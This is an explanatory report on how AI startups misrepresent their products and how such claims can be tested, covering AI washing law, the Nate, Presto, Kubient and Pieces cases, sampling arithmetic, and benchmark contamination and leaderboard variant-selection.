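# Misrepresentation by AI startups: how false claims are found and why they matter for safety organisations

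## What counts as misrepresentation and how common it is

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about what their software can do, how many customers pay for it, who designed it and how safe it is. Outsiders can check few of these claims, so investors commit money, customers sign contracts and governments write rules largely on the companies' word. Misrepresentation is a false statement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, on which someone else may rely. Its best-known form in this industry is AI washing, which means falsely claiming that a product or company uses AI, or exaggerating how much or how well it does.

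This kind of misrepresentation predates AI startups. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, starts with Theranos and Nikola. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Theranos's blood analyser could run only a limited number of the promised tests, and that the prototype truck in a Nikola promotional video was rolling down a slope. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

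Misrepresentation can harm safety organisations as well as shareholders. Safety organisations (the research groups, companies, evaluators, funders and campaigns whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI) depend heavily on what developers say about their own systems. Some are also start-ups, with investors and claims of their own.

### One product, several kinds of untruth

The plainest form of misrepresentation is a claim that the speaker knows is false. For example, the founder of a start-up that sells software for paying invoices might tell an investor that the software processed 95% of last month's invoices with no human help, knowing that contractors typed in most of them.

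If the founder had read the 95% off a log that omitted the contractors' work because of a bug, the claim would be just as false, but it would be an honest error. It would become misrepresentation if the founder learned of the bug and left the figure in the slides. The same false claim can therefore be an honest error or misrepresentation, depending on what the founder knew or would have known after a reasonable check.

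A true statement can also mislead. "Every invoice last month cleared within an hour" may be accurate, but in a pitch about automation it leads the investor to believe that software cleared the invoices, even if staff did it by hand.

"By next December our software will process 95% of invoices with no human help" is a forecast. If the figure turns out to be 60%, the founder was wrong but committed no offence. The forecast was misleading if the founder never believed it, or if the engineers had already explained why it could not happen.

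Lawyers call a claim like "Ours is the smartest way to pay a bill" puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to prove true or false. The law generally does not punish it.

Puffery can be harder to recognise than that example suggests. The lending company Upstart told investors that its AI model had a "significant advantage" over FICO credit scores and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) reports that a federal court in Ohio allowed investors to sue over both statements, partly because the complaint alleged that the model lacked these "verifiable advantages". The court did not find that Upstart had deceived anyone, and Christie and Manningham represent investors in such suits. Still, the word "verifiable" is a good guide, since a claim is probably not puffery if someone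 could run a comparison and find it false.

### What companies misstate, and to whom

The invoice figure is a claim about what the product does. AI companies also misstate their commercial success, for example by counting free-trial users as customers or inflating annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income scaled up to a full year. They misstate the credentials of the people behind the product by listing degrees they don't have, or name advisers who never agreed to advise. They can also misstate safety. A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe enough, or that the company carried out a test, safeguard or commitment it has described.

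Investors, partners, customers, policymakers and the public often hear different versions of these claims because they want different things. An investor hopes that the invoice software can take on a thousand new clients without a thousand new staff, so its reliance on contractors is bad news. A hospital buying the same software may be relieved to learn that people check the payments. A legislator drafting rules for autonomous systems may hear that the product merely assists human clerks. Each description might be defensible alone, but they cannot all be complete. The three audiences rarely compare what they were told, since the pitch is private and the contract is usually confidential. Comparing the versions is an easy and rather powerful check for anyone who can obtain them.

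Financial incentives mostly favour overstatement. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in the footwear company Allbirds rose about 600% after a vague announcement in April 2026 that it would turn to AI. The business school HEC Paris estimates that the label "AI start-up" can attract 15% to 50% more funding for young companies. Companies can also have a reason to understate their investment in AI. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju sets out the case for "AI hushing", where a company does this to avoid tipping off its rivals.

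### The legal tests

Two provisions of American law are the main protections for investors against misrepresentation. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits fraud in the offer or sale of securities. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits fraud in connection with any purchase or sale. Both apply to a start-up raising its first round as well as to a company on the stock exchange, as Nisli explains on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s site. Founders sometimes wrongly talk as though securities law begins when a company goes public.

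Under both provisions the false statement must be material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. The 95% figure would qualify because the whole business depends on it, while a wrong founding date rarely would. Cases in between are harder to judge, and Nisli points out that materiality is less clear when a company has exaggerated something real instead of inventing it.

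The provisions differ in how much intent they require. Under Rule 10b-5, the accuser must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Under parts of Section 17(a), carelessness is enough, though courts mostly let only the government bring claims under that section. A criminal conviction requires wilful deception.

These gradations affect enforcement. In January 2025 the SEC settled with the restaurant-technology company Presto, which had told investors that its AI product removed the need for human intervention when it had not. The SEC alleged only negligence and imposed no fine. Within four months prosecutors had charged the founder of the shopping app Nate over his claims about its AI; he has pleaded not guilty. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, by Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, treats the claims in the two cases as much the same, though their law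 firm represented Presto, which gives them some reason to stress the likeness. They acknowledge that the Nate indictment also alleges active concealment, which would suggest that the false claims were deliberate rather than careless.

Investors who sue on their own behalf must also show that the misstatement caused their loss. A listed company that attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast can usually defeat a private suit over it, but Congress did not extend this protection to start-ups that have yet to go public. Most defendants in the SEC's AI cases have settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to Quinn Emanuel, this leaves the outer limits of liability in AI cases unclear.

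The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers by policing advertising in the United States. It requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. A company that advertises the 95% figure for the invoice software without adequate evidence breaks this rule, even if its founder sincerely believes the figure. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the software falls short of 95%.

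People who buy neither a startup's shares nor its software have much less legal protection against false claims, though California now bars developers of the most advanced models from making false statements about safety.

### What the lawsuit counts measure

The most regular figures on frequency count securities class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of everyone who bought the shares over some period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) lists five AI-related suits in US federal courts in 2020, eight in 2021, six in 2022, seven in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be almost double that of 2025.

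Other counts of AI-related suits in the same courts differ slightly from Cornerstone's. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) also reports 16 for 2025, but 51 for 2020 to 2025, while Cornerstone's yearly figures add up to 57. The D&O Diary's *Federal Court Securities Suit Filings Declined Slightly in 2025* (2026) reports 14 for 2025, out of 205 securities class actions of every kind. Alston & Bird's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, while Cornerstone's count for that half is one below its 2025 total. With numbers this small, a couple of judgement calls about what is "AI-related" can change the main finding.

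The label "AI-related" also covers much more than AI washing, so "16 AI-related suits" does not mean that 16 companies were accused of faking their AI. Cornerstone Research include a suit if the company develops AI, makes products for AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business, and the allegations relate to AI. Five of the 15 suits in early 2026 involved data centres. Secretariat sort their cases into AI washing, failure to disclose the risks or limits of AI, and algorithms that went wrong. The mix may also be shifting. According to The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI-Related Disclosure Suit* (2025), plaintiffs increasingly accuse companies of playing down the risks that AI poses to them, whereas earlier plaintiffs mostly accused companies of overselling their abilities.

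Even if all 15 suits of early 2026 were about AI washing and each named a different company on the two main American exchanges, they would have reached only about 0.3% of the 5,134 companies listed there. That figure doesn't measure how many companies mislead, because some of the accused will have done nothing wrong and other companies mislead without being sued. Lawyers look for cases where shareholders have lost money, and shareholders have no loss to sue over if a company exaggerates while its share price keeps rising. AI-related suits made up 13% of the class actions that Cornerstone Research analysed for that half-year, but 73% of the fall in market value at the end of the periods in dispute ($385 billion out of $529 billion).

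Courts also rarely settle who was right. Three securities class actions reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, an unusually high number for six months, and none concerned a company's claims about its AI.

### Comparing the talk with the hiring

Economists have tried a more direct approach, measuring the gap between what companies say about AI and what they do. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) does this for 721 listed American firms from 2016 to mid-2024. To measure what firms said, Li searched executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls for AI terms and used a language model to keep only the passages about the firm's own current, in-house work. To measure what they did, which the paper calls "AI walk", Li used employees' résumés to calculate the share of each firm's jobs that involved AI.

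The hiring measure seems to reflect real AI activity, since firms with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, and those patents drew more citations. Talking more about AI did not predict either. Firms that talk more about AI also employ more AI staff, largely because big, rich companies do more of both. When Li compared each firm with itself over time, heavier talk did not predict more AI hiring at any point in the following two years. The link between AI talk and AI staffing held before 2019 and weakened afterwards.

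Investors still rewarded AI talk at first. In a later version of the work, Li reports that shares rose by about an extra 0.2% in the three days around an earnings call for each standard deviation of additional AI talk, but that within a year the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. Firms also talked up AI much more when a call fell within a week of a planned share sale, without a matching increase in hiring, which is hard to explain unless some of them were exaggerating deliberately.

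The later version also counts 246 "AI washing incidents" between 2016 and mid-2022, in which a firm described plans for in-house AI and then hired no AI staff in the next two years. By the definitions above, many of these could be failed forecasts. Firms cut budgets and drop plans, and a résumé database will miss some people who did the work. The incidents show a lack of follow-through, but one would need to see inside the firms to know how often executives never meant to carry out the plans. A bigger problem for anyone interested in start-ups is that Li left out the technology sector, in order to study firms that use AI rather than those that sell it, so the data exclude the companies most like an AI start-up.

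*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of about 2,300 Chinese listed companies, comes closer to giving a rate. It classes 12.4% of its company-quarters as high in AI rhetoric and low in AI investment. That figure is a share of quarters rather than companies, and it would change if the researchers set different cut-offs for "high" and "low".

Two further studies deal only with what companies say. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined some 33,000 SEC filings by S&P 500 companies, using a language model to classify the passages about AI and a hand-checked sample of 1,000 to correct its mistakes. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, such passages became 6.3 times as frequent. Those describing AI actually in use became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. General or unclear remarks grew as a share, while plans and pilot projects did not.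 Some of the general or unclear remarks are useful warnings about risk. Karasan does not test whether any of the statements are true.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings call transcripts. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that roughly 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity were about the future, compared with 74% of other sentences about productivity. Forecasts and vague remarks are the hardest statements to prove false, so more talk about AI need not bring a matching rise in provable misstatements.

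### Why nobody knows the rate among start-ups

In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups and found little evidence of AI in 40% of them, as Barclays (2019) reported. People still cite this figure as a measure of misrepresentation, but it shows how badly others classified start-ups, not how many start-ups lied. The label had often come from third-party websites rather than the companies, as The Quint noted at the time, and many of the companies did not advertise themselves as AI businesses. The survey also predates the generative AI boom.

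There is little newer research on start-ups. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) uses posts by about 1,800 Chinese start-ups on the messaging platform WeChat to infer how much AI each had adopted. This may be a sensible way to study adoption, but it does little to help find false claims, because a start-up that exaggerated its AI in those posts could look like a heavy adopter.

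A reliable estimate of how common misrepresentation is would require drawing a random sample from a list of start-ups, recording what each company had told investors and customers, and testing every claim. Nobody has done this. Counting exposed cases can't replace such a study, because it doesn't show how many cases stay hidden. For example, ten exposed frauds among 1,000 start-ups could mean that 1% of the companies misled people and all of them were caught, or that 20% did and only one in twenty of those was caught.

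Many probably do stay hidden, because start-ups hold no public earnings calls and have no public share price that could collapse. Most raise money under an exemption called Regulation D, which generally requires them to file a short notice with the SEC but, as Nisli points out, does not require routine review of their fundraising materials. If the invoice company's founder shows the 95% slide to two seed investors in a private meeting, the claim will not appear in any of these data unless an investor or employee reports it.

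## Testing whether a product does what its maker says

Anyone checking a claim should first write it down word for word, with the date and the people who heard or read it, because founders revise their slides and can easily disown a paraphrase. The consultancy StoneTurn advises companies to list their own AI claims, each with the performance figure that supports it, and then compare the claims with documents and technical tests. An investor, customer or journalist can do much the same from outside the company.

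The next step is to restate the claim so that an observation could refute it. In February 2020 an investor's employee asked Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, for its "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%", and that it was above 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. But he said the 93% to 97% range covered "the automation piece only", left out problems such as declined cards, and assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world".

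No observation could refute that answer. It gives no period, "success" could mean several things, and Nate had no user base that represented the entire world. A testable version would be "Of all the orders that users placed through Nate in January 2020, software completed at least 93% without a person typing or clicking anything." Anyone who could see how Nate handled the January orders could check that claim. The investor could also have sent it to Saniger and asked him to confirm it in writing. An honest founder might well have corrected the figure. A founder's refusal to commit to any version is a good reason to investigate further, though it doesn't prove anything.

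### The case against Nate

Saniger has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges, and the government's account of what happened at Nate remains a set of allegations.

Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A shopper who found trainers on a retailer's site would tap once in the app, and Nate would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and place the order. The pitch materials described an app "able to transact online without human intervention". Saniger told one early investor that neural networks processed the purchases and that an average order took ten seconds. Investors also cared how the app placed orders. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025) explains that Nate presented its AI as an advantage over bots (simple scripts that fill in forms), which are costly and easy for shopping sites to detect. Human clerks would have been even less attractive, since the company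 would need more of them as orders grew.

Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", entered Nate's orders by hand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* gives the app's real automation rate as "effectively zero percent". Saniger, Nate's founder, had acquired AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, quotes the indictment's claim that automation was "always the goal" but "never the reality".

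Two venture funds each invested $4 million within about five weeks of the 93% reply. A larger round brought in roughly $34 million by June 2021, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that month. The SEC alleges that on 11 June an employee who worked on automation told him on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

Few people inside Nate could have contradicted the pitch. Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other staff. He also restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, saying the data was a "trade secret".

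In October 2021 a natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog of purchases. Saniger then had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup, according to the indictment quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). That autumn Nate's engineers also built bots that took over some of the orders, although Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use bots.

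The public first heard about the call centre in 2022, when the news site The Information reported that workers in the Philippines had manually entered a significant portion of the previous year's transactions. The government later made the stronger allegation that people had handled all or nearly all purchases manually before the autumn of 2021. Even after the article, according to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly maintained that people helped only with payment risk, labelling and training data, and certain "edge cases". Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

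### Checks that Nate passed

Before one of the funds invested its $4 million, Saniger arranged for an employee of the fund to test the app by buying something. The purchase went through, and the employee came away believing that the app worked as Saniger had described. But a test purchase can't show whether software or a person placed the order, which was the point in dispute.

The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that every test purchase would succeed, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could rush through any orders those people placed later. An investor who waited a week and then bought a kettle without warning would still have got unusually good service if they used the email address Saniger knew. Interviews with ordinary employees would probably not have revealed the deception either,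 because most of them did not know how the orders went through.

Staged demonstrations are older than AI start-ups. One example is Nikola's promotional video of a truck that was rolling down a slope. The SEC said that such material gave investors the false impression that the company had reached key technical milestones, and Nikola paid a $125 million penalty without admitting or denying this. Someone who knew nothing about fuel cells could have tested whether the truck moved under its own power by choosing an uphill road for the demonstration.

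Editing can also make a weak product look good. If a product works on 5% of attempts and the company films twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A video of that success would look just like a video of a product that always works. A viewer should therefore ask how many attempts the company made and request the uncut recording of all of them. It is better still for the viewer to supply the inputs on the day and watch without a break until the result appears.

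### Tests that hidden workers might fail

Nate allegedly used hidden human labour, meaning work by people that a company presents as the work of software. People are slower than software, work in shifts and have to be paid. Each of these differences suggests a test, although a determined company can evade most of these tests.

The simplest test is to use the product without telling anyone. The tester opens an account under a name and email address that the company has no reason to recognise, and pays with an ordinary card. This would have got round Nate's VIP list. A company can defeat the test by treating every new account as a possible investor, but that gets expensive as it gains customers.

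The tester should also time the response. Saniger's ten-second figure was much easier to check than his 93%, because anyone could have tested it with a stopwatch and a dozen cheap purchases. The timing should end when the retailer receives the order, since an app can display a tick while the order is still in a queue. According to The Information, Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer had pressed the button. The retailer's confirmation email would often have revealed the delay.

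Slow service alone doesn't prove that people are doing the work, because software can also be slow. A company can disguise its clerks by adding a delay to every order and blaming security checks, but it is harder to disguise how the delay changes with demand. If ten clerks are on shift and each order takes five minutes, they will need 25 minutes to clear fifty orders placed at once, while software with enough computing power would handle the fiftieth about as fast as the first. A tester can therefore place a burst of orders from unrelated accounts and look for a queue. The result can mislead, because spare staff can absorb a small burst and overloaded servers can also produce a queue. The October 2021 disaster in the Philippines was a more telling test than any investor could have arranged, because a disaster there should not delay software that buys shoes from American websites.

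Testing a product at night can fail to reveal human workers. Manila is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of New York, so an order placed in New York at midnight reaches a Philippine call centre around lunchtime. The tester has to guess where the workers are and test during their night or on a local public holiday. Call centres also run night shifts, and a company with a second centre in Romania could cover most of the clock with day shifts. Steady service around the clock therefore isn't good evidence against human labour, although a slowdown at particular hours is good evidence for it.

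Testing a product on new inputs can expose a different kind of exaggeration. According to the SEC, Nate's bots could complete purchases only on websites that Nate had specifically trained them on. Saniger's own slides described how bots "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site" or permanently changes its design. A tester could therefore have ordered from an obscure shop, or from one that had redesigned its checkout the day before. This test can't detect hidden workers, because a person could easily use the new page, and a speed test can't detect bots. Nate claimed that its system was both fast and adaptable, so a tester could have combined the two tests by checking for ten-second orders from unfamiliar shops, which would have been hard for either clerks or simple bots to produce.

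### Logs and payroll

Someone with access to the company can check how it handles each order. The best evidence is usually the raw log, which automatically records each step, its time and the account that carried it out. If a person completed the order, the log should show a login, some pauses and perhaps a corrected typo. If the allegations are right, the investor could have got an answer from Nate's dashboard in minutes, and "trade secret" is a weak reason to refuse access to somebody about to invest $4 million under a confidentiality agreement.

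A company can edit a log before handing it over, so the tester can secretly place some orders and then ask to see every order from that week. If the secret orders are missing, or their times don't match the retailer's emails, the log is incomplete or altered. Reading the log on the live system is also safer than accepting a spreadsheet.

Payroll is harder to disguise, and simple arithmetic can test whether it fits the claimed level of automation. Suppose Nate employed 200 contractors, each working 160 hours a month, and each order took them five minutes. Five minutes is generous, since The Information described the app as saving shoppers a minute or two of typing. The contractors could then have processed 384,000 orders a month. If software had completed 93% of orders, those 384,000 would be the remaining 7%, and Nate would have been handling about 5.5 million orders a month and collecting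 about $5.5 million in fees at $1 per order. The Information reported that transaction volumes never took off. An investor who knew only the headcount and the revenue could have seen that something was wrong.

The computing bill provides a cross-check. If neural networks process every order, the cost of running them should rise and fall with the number of orders, while the wage bill should barely move. A large bill for developing a model doesn't show that customers are using it. Companies can hide the wages of people who process orders by paying them through an agency, or by recording their work as customer support or data labelling. Many honest AI companies employ people to label data, so the tester should ask how many hours went on each task and compare the answer with a few weeks of shift records.

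### Presto and the meaning of "intervention"

Presto's case shows why the wording of a claim matters. Its product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-through restaurants. Between January 2022 and January 2023, investor presentations reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. Presto used the term interchangeably with "non-intervention" rate. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), these figures counted interventions by restaurant staff but left out those by people elsewhere.

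In September 2022, Presto began installing units that ran on its own technology but relied on people outside the restaurant. In the original version, software turned the customer's speech into text, an agent in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software converted the confirmation back into speech. Agents entered every order this way. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed agents to enter about 70% of orders. A restaurant using the original version could therefore have had a "non-intervention" rate of 95% even though agents entered all of its orders.

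A visit to the restaurant would not have exposed this, because the driver would have heard an automated voice and the staff would have been busy with other work. A burst of cars might have produced a queue, but queues are normal at a drive-through. The useful test was to ask "intervention by whom?" and then to ask for the payroll. Presto's executives had noticed the ambiguity. One warned colleagues in October 2022 that talk of an automation rate implied there was no supervision, "which isn't true", and another complained in January 2023 that investors did not know "AI is doing NONE of the work".

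Presto's measure would have been reasonable in a sales brochure that explained it, since a restaurant owner mainly wants to know how often the restaurant's own staff must step in. For an investor, intervention by workers in Manila matters as much as intervention by restaurant staff. Presto also made claims that were false under any definition. It stated in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* quotes the company as saying in August 2023 that it took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

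Presto also referred to "our technology" in its filings, although from November 2021 to September 2022 every unit it had in commercial use ran on speech recognition from a supplier called Hi Auto. Reselling a supplier's software is ordinary business, but investors value a company differently if it owns the software. (Model substitution, where a company serves users a different model from the one it names, relies on a similar confusion.) The performance figures for those units also came from Hi Auto. Presto had not verified them and did not understand in detail how much human help Hi Auto's system needed.

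In August 2023 employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether its supplier provided the underlying AI, whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if the supplier left, and whether Presto owned the entire technology in any of its contracts. These questions are worth asking any AI start-up, and the licence agreement should answer most of them. Between October and December, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed the supplier's role and its own reliance on human agents, who it said were there to ensure accuracy. It also reported that restaurants using its own technology had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, which was below 95% even by Presto's preferred measure. Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

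### Kubient's results without data

Nate and Presto completed their customers' orders, but Kubient, an advertising-technology company, centred its sales pitch on a product test that never took place. Kubient sold software called KAI, which was supposed to spot fake views of online adverts. Its offering documents of August 2020 said that two large clients had tried KAI on hundreds of millions of rows of data and that it was catching "approximately 300% more digital ad fraud" than the clients' existing partners.

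The figure has to be restated before anyone can test it. "300% more" means four times as much, so if the existing partners caught 100 fake views, KAI would have caught 400. That is possible only if the partners were catching no more than a quarter of the fraud. The figure also leaves out genuine views mistaken for fake ones. A program that labelled every view as fake would catch all the fraud but would be useless because it would also flag every genuine view. A proper test would mix a known number of fake views into genuine traffic, run KAI and its rivals on the same mixture, and count the fakes each caught and the genuine views each wrongly flagged.

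According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024), these clients never sent Kubient any data, so it had no results from them. The founder, Paul Roberts, asked one employee to fill two folders with data from other customers, and another to write "sample" reports using figures he supplied. The reports then went to the company's independent auditor as evidence of completed work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes the later reports as based on made-up metrics with no underlying data. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

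Neither checking the paperwork nor asking the client exposed the scheme. The finance chief noticed that the reports and the invoices gave different quantities of data, asked Roberts whether to change the reports to match, and did so when he agreed. The auditor then received a contract, invoices and reports that were all consistent. In December 2020, Roberts told the client that the test might have used the wrong data and offered to repeat it. The client replied that it had "received a ton of value" and did not need a new scan. The client was hardly neutral, since Kubient had agreed to pay it almost exactly what it was paying Kubient.

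An employee who had helped develop KAI opened the folders, found that the data belonged to other customers, and told the chair of the audit committee the same day. Anyone checking a reported result should likewise trace a few lines of the report back to the original input and find out where that input came from. If a company says it has analysed hundreds of millions of rows, there should be a record of the transfer at both ends. The two parties could still fake that record, so a fresh test on data the checker supplies is stronger.

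### How many cases are enough

For all these methods, the number of orders or documents to examine depends mostly on how far the claim is from the truth.

Suppose an investor in Nate could check in the log whether a person had handled an order. If software completed 93% of orders, a randomly chosen order would have a 7% chance of being manual, and the chance of three all being manual would be 0.07³, or about 3 in 10,000. If the real automation rate was close to zero, as the government alleges, checking three orders would almost certainly have been enough to discredit the claim.

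Three automated orders would have been much less informative. A product that automates only half of its orders will pass that test one time in eight. The investor needs a bigger sample to estimate a rate than to catch a gross falsehood. With 100 random orders and a true rate near 93%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or five percentage points either way. If 93 of the 100 were automated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98%. That result would be enough to reject a rate of 60%, but not to tell 93% from 97%, the two ends of Saniger's range. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 2,500 orders.

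These figures assume that the orders are random and independent. Three orders from a shop that had just changed its website might all need a person for the same reason, so the sample should spread across shops, days and hours. A larger sample doesn't correct bias. Ten thousand orders from people on Nate's VIP list would give a very precise estimate of how Nate treated those people, but not of how it treated other customers.

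### Pieces Technologies and very rare errors

Testing claims about rare errors requires far larger samples. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Such software can hallucinate, meaning it produces false or misleading statements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal.

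A checker who examines a random sample of 300,000 cases and finds no severe error can say with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in *n* cases would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to about 5% at 300,000 cases. In general, the number of cases needed is about three divided by the claimed rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the sample contains one severe error, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

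Pieces had enough summaries to test, since it had announced more than 5.4 million. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe error, if the rate counts summaries and not sentences or individual facts. But if a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A company might use software to screen the summaries first, but if the software catches only half of the severe errors, the sample has to double.

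Few hospitals could afford this. One that checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the advertised limit. Disproving the claim would take far fewer summaries. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital would have only about a 1% chance of finding at least one severe error in 1,000 summaries. Finding two or three would therefore be a strong reason to reject the advertised figure. Hospitals that can't confirm such a low rate can still keep checking a modest random sample for errors.

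In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. The office said its investigation had found the advertised metrics "likely inaccurate". The state also alleged that the claims "may have violated" its law on deceptive trade practices, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Neither statement is a finding that the true error rate was higher than advertised.

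Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. According to Healthcare Dive, the company said the settlement was not financial. In a reply that Alder published in The HIPAA Journal, Pieces objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of risk to the public. It said the dispute concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under a system that ranks hallucinations by severity, and that the industry had no common system for doing so.

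The lack of a common system is a fair point in the company's defence, but it also makes the advertised number harder to interpret. If a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy and a nurse notices before anyone gives the drug, one reviewer might call the error severe and another might call it moderate because no harm followed. A company that writes the scale and grades its own errors can reach almost any rate without changing its software. Before counting anything, a hospital would need the written definition of "severe", the unit the rate counts, and the names, or at least the qualifications, of the graders.

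The settlement requires Pieces to provide some of this. For five years, according to the AI Incident Database, the company must define any such metric in its marketing and explain how it calculated the figure. It can avoid this disclosure by hiring an independent auditor whose findings support its claims. A hospital could rely on the auditor's approval most if the auditor also chose which summaries to examine and could publish an unfavourable result.

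## Checking benchmark scores and which model produced them

Companies that sell language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and then generate their own) usually back their claims with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A claim like "our model scored 90%" can be as incomplete as Nate's 93%, although it looks easier to check because the questions are often public. A reader needs to know which model was tested, whether its training data included the questions, what settings the company used, and how many times the company ran the test before publishing a score.

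### How a true score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, since developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a 1,000-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 300. It will get those 300 right, plus 420 of the other 700, and score 72%. The company can truthfully report 72%, but a customer with new problems should expect 60%.

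A developer can also get this effect on purpose by training the model on reworded test questions or on new ones that closely resemble them. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher cited by The Decoder (2024), considered this easy enough to set as student homework. Searching the training data for exact copies of the test questions might not detect it.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can mislead readers even without contamination. If a company compares its model with an equally good rival on twenty benchmarks, its model will score higher on about ten by chance, and a table showing only those ten will make it look consistently better.

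Test settings also affect scores. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem. If a company gives its own model five attempts at each problem and counts any success, that model will score 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, while a rival given one attempt will score 50%. Real models fail some problems every time, so the gap would be smaller in practice. A company can also handicap a rival by testing an old version of it, or by using a prompt that suits only its own model.

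A company can exaggerate its advance over earlier research by leaving some of that research out. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra, on problems that the company said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results relied on ideas from recent papers. One, on how tightly balls fit together in spaces of many dimensions, used an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other drew on papers from 2016 and 2019.

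OpenAI then corrected the wording of its announcement. Miller argues that the company effectively plagiarised his work. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, thought OpenAI's own mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas, and blamed the publicity. The complaints were about credit and novelty, not whether the proofs were correct, so exposing the problem required people who knew the literature rather than a rerun of the model.

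### Llama 4 and the best of 27 attempts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena) type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 17 points would win about 52% of the votes between them.

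*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

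If a company submits 27 identical copies of one model, each copy's score will differ slightly from the true value by luck, because different visitors vote on it. If these errors follow a normal distribution, each copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be almost exactly two standard deviations above the mean.

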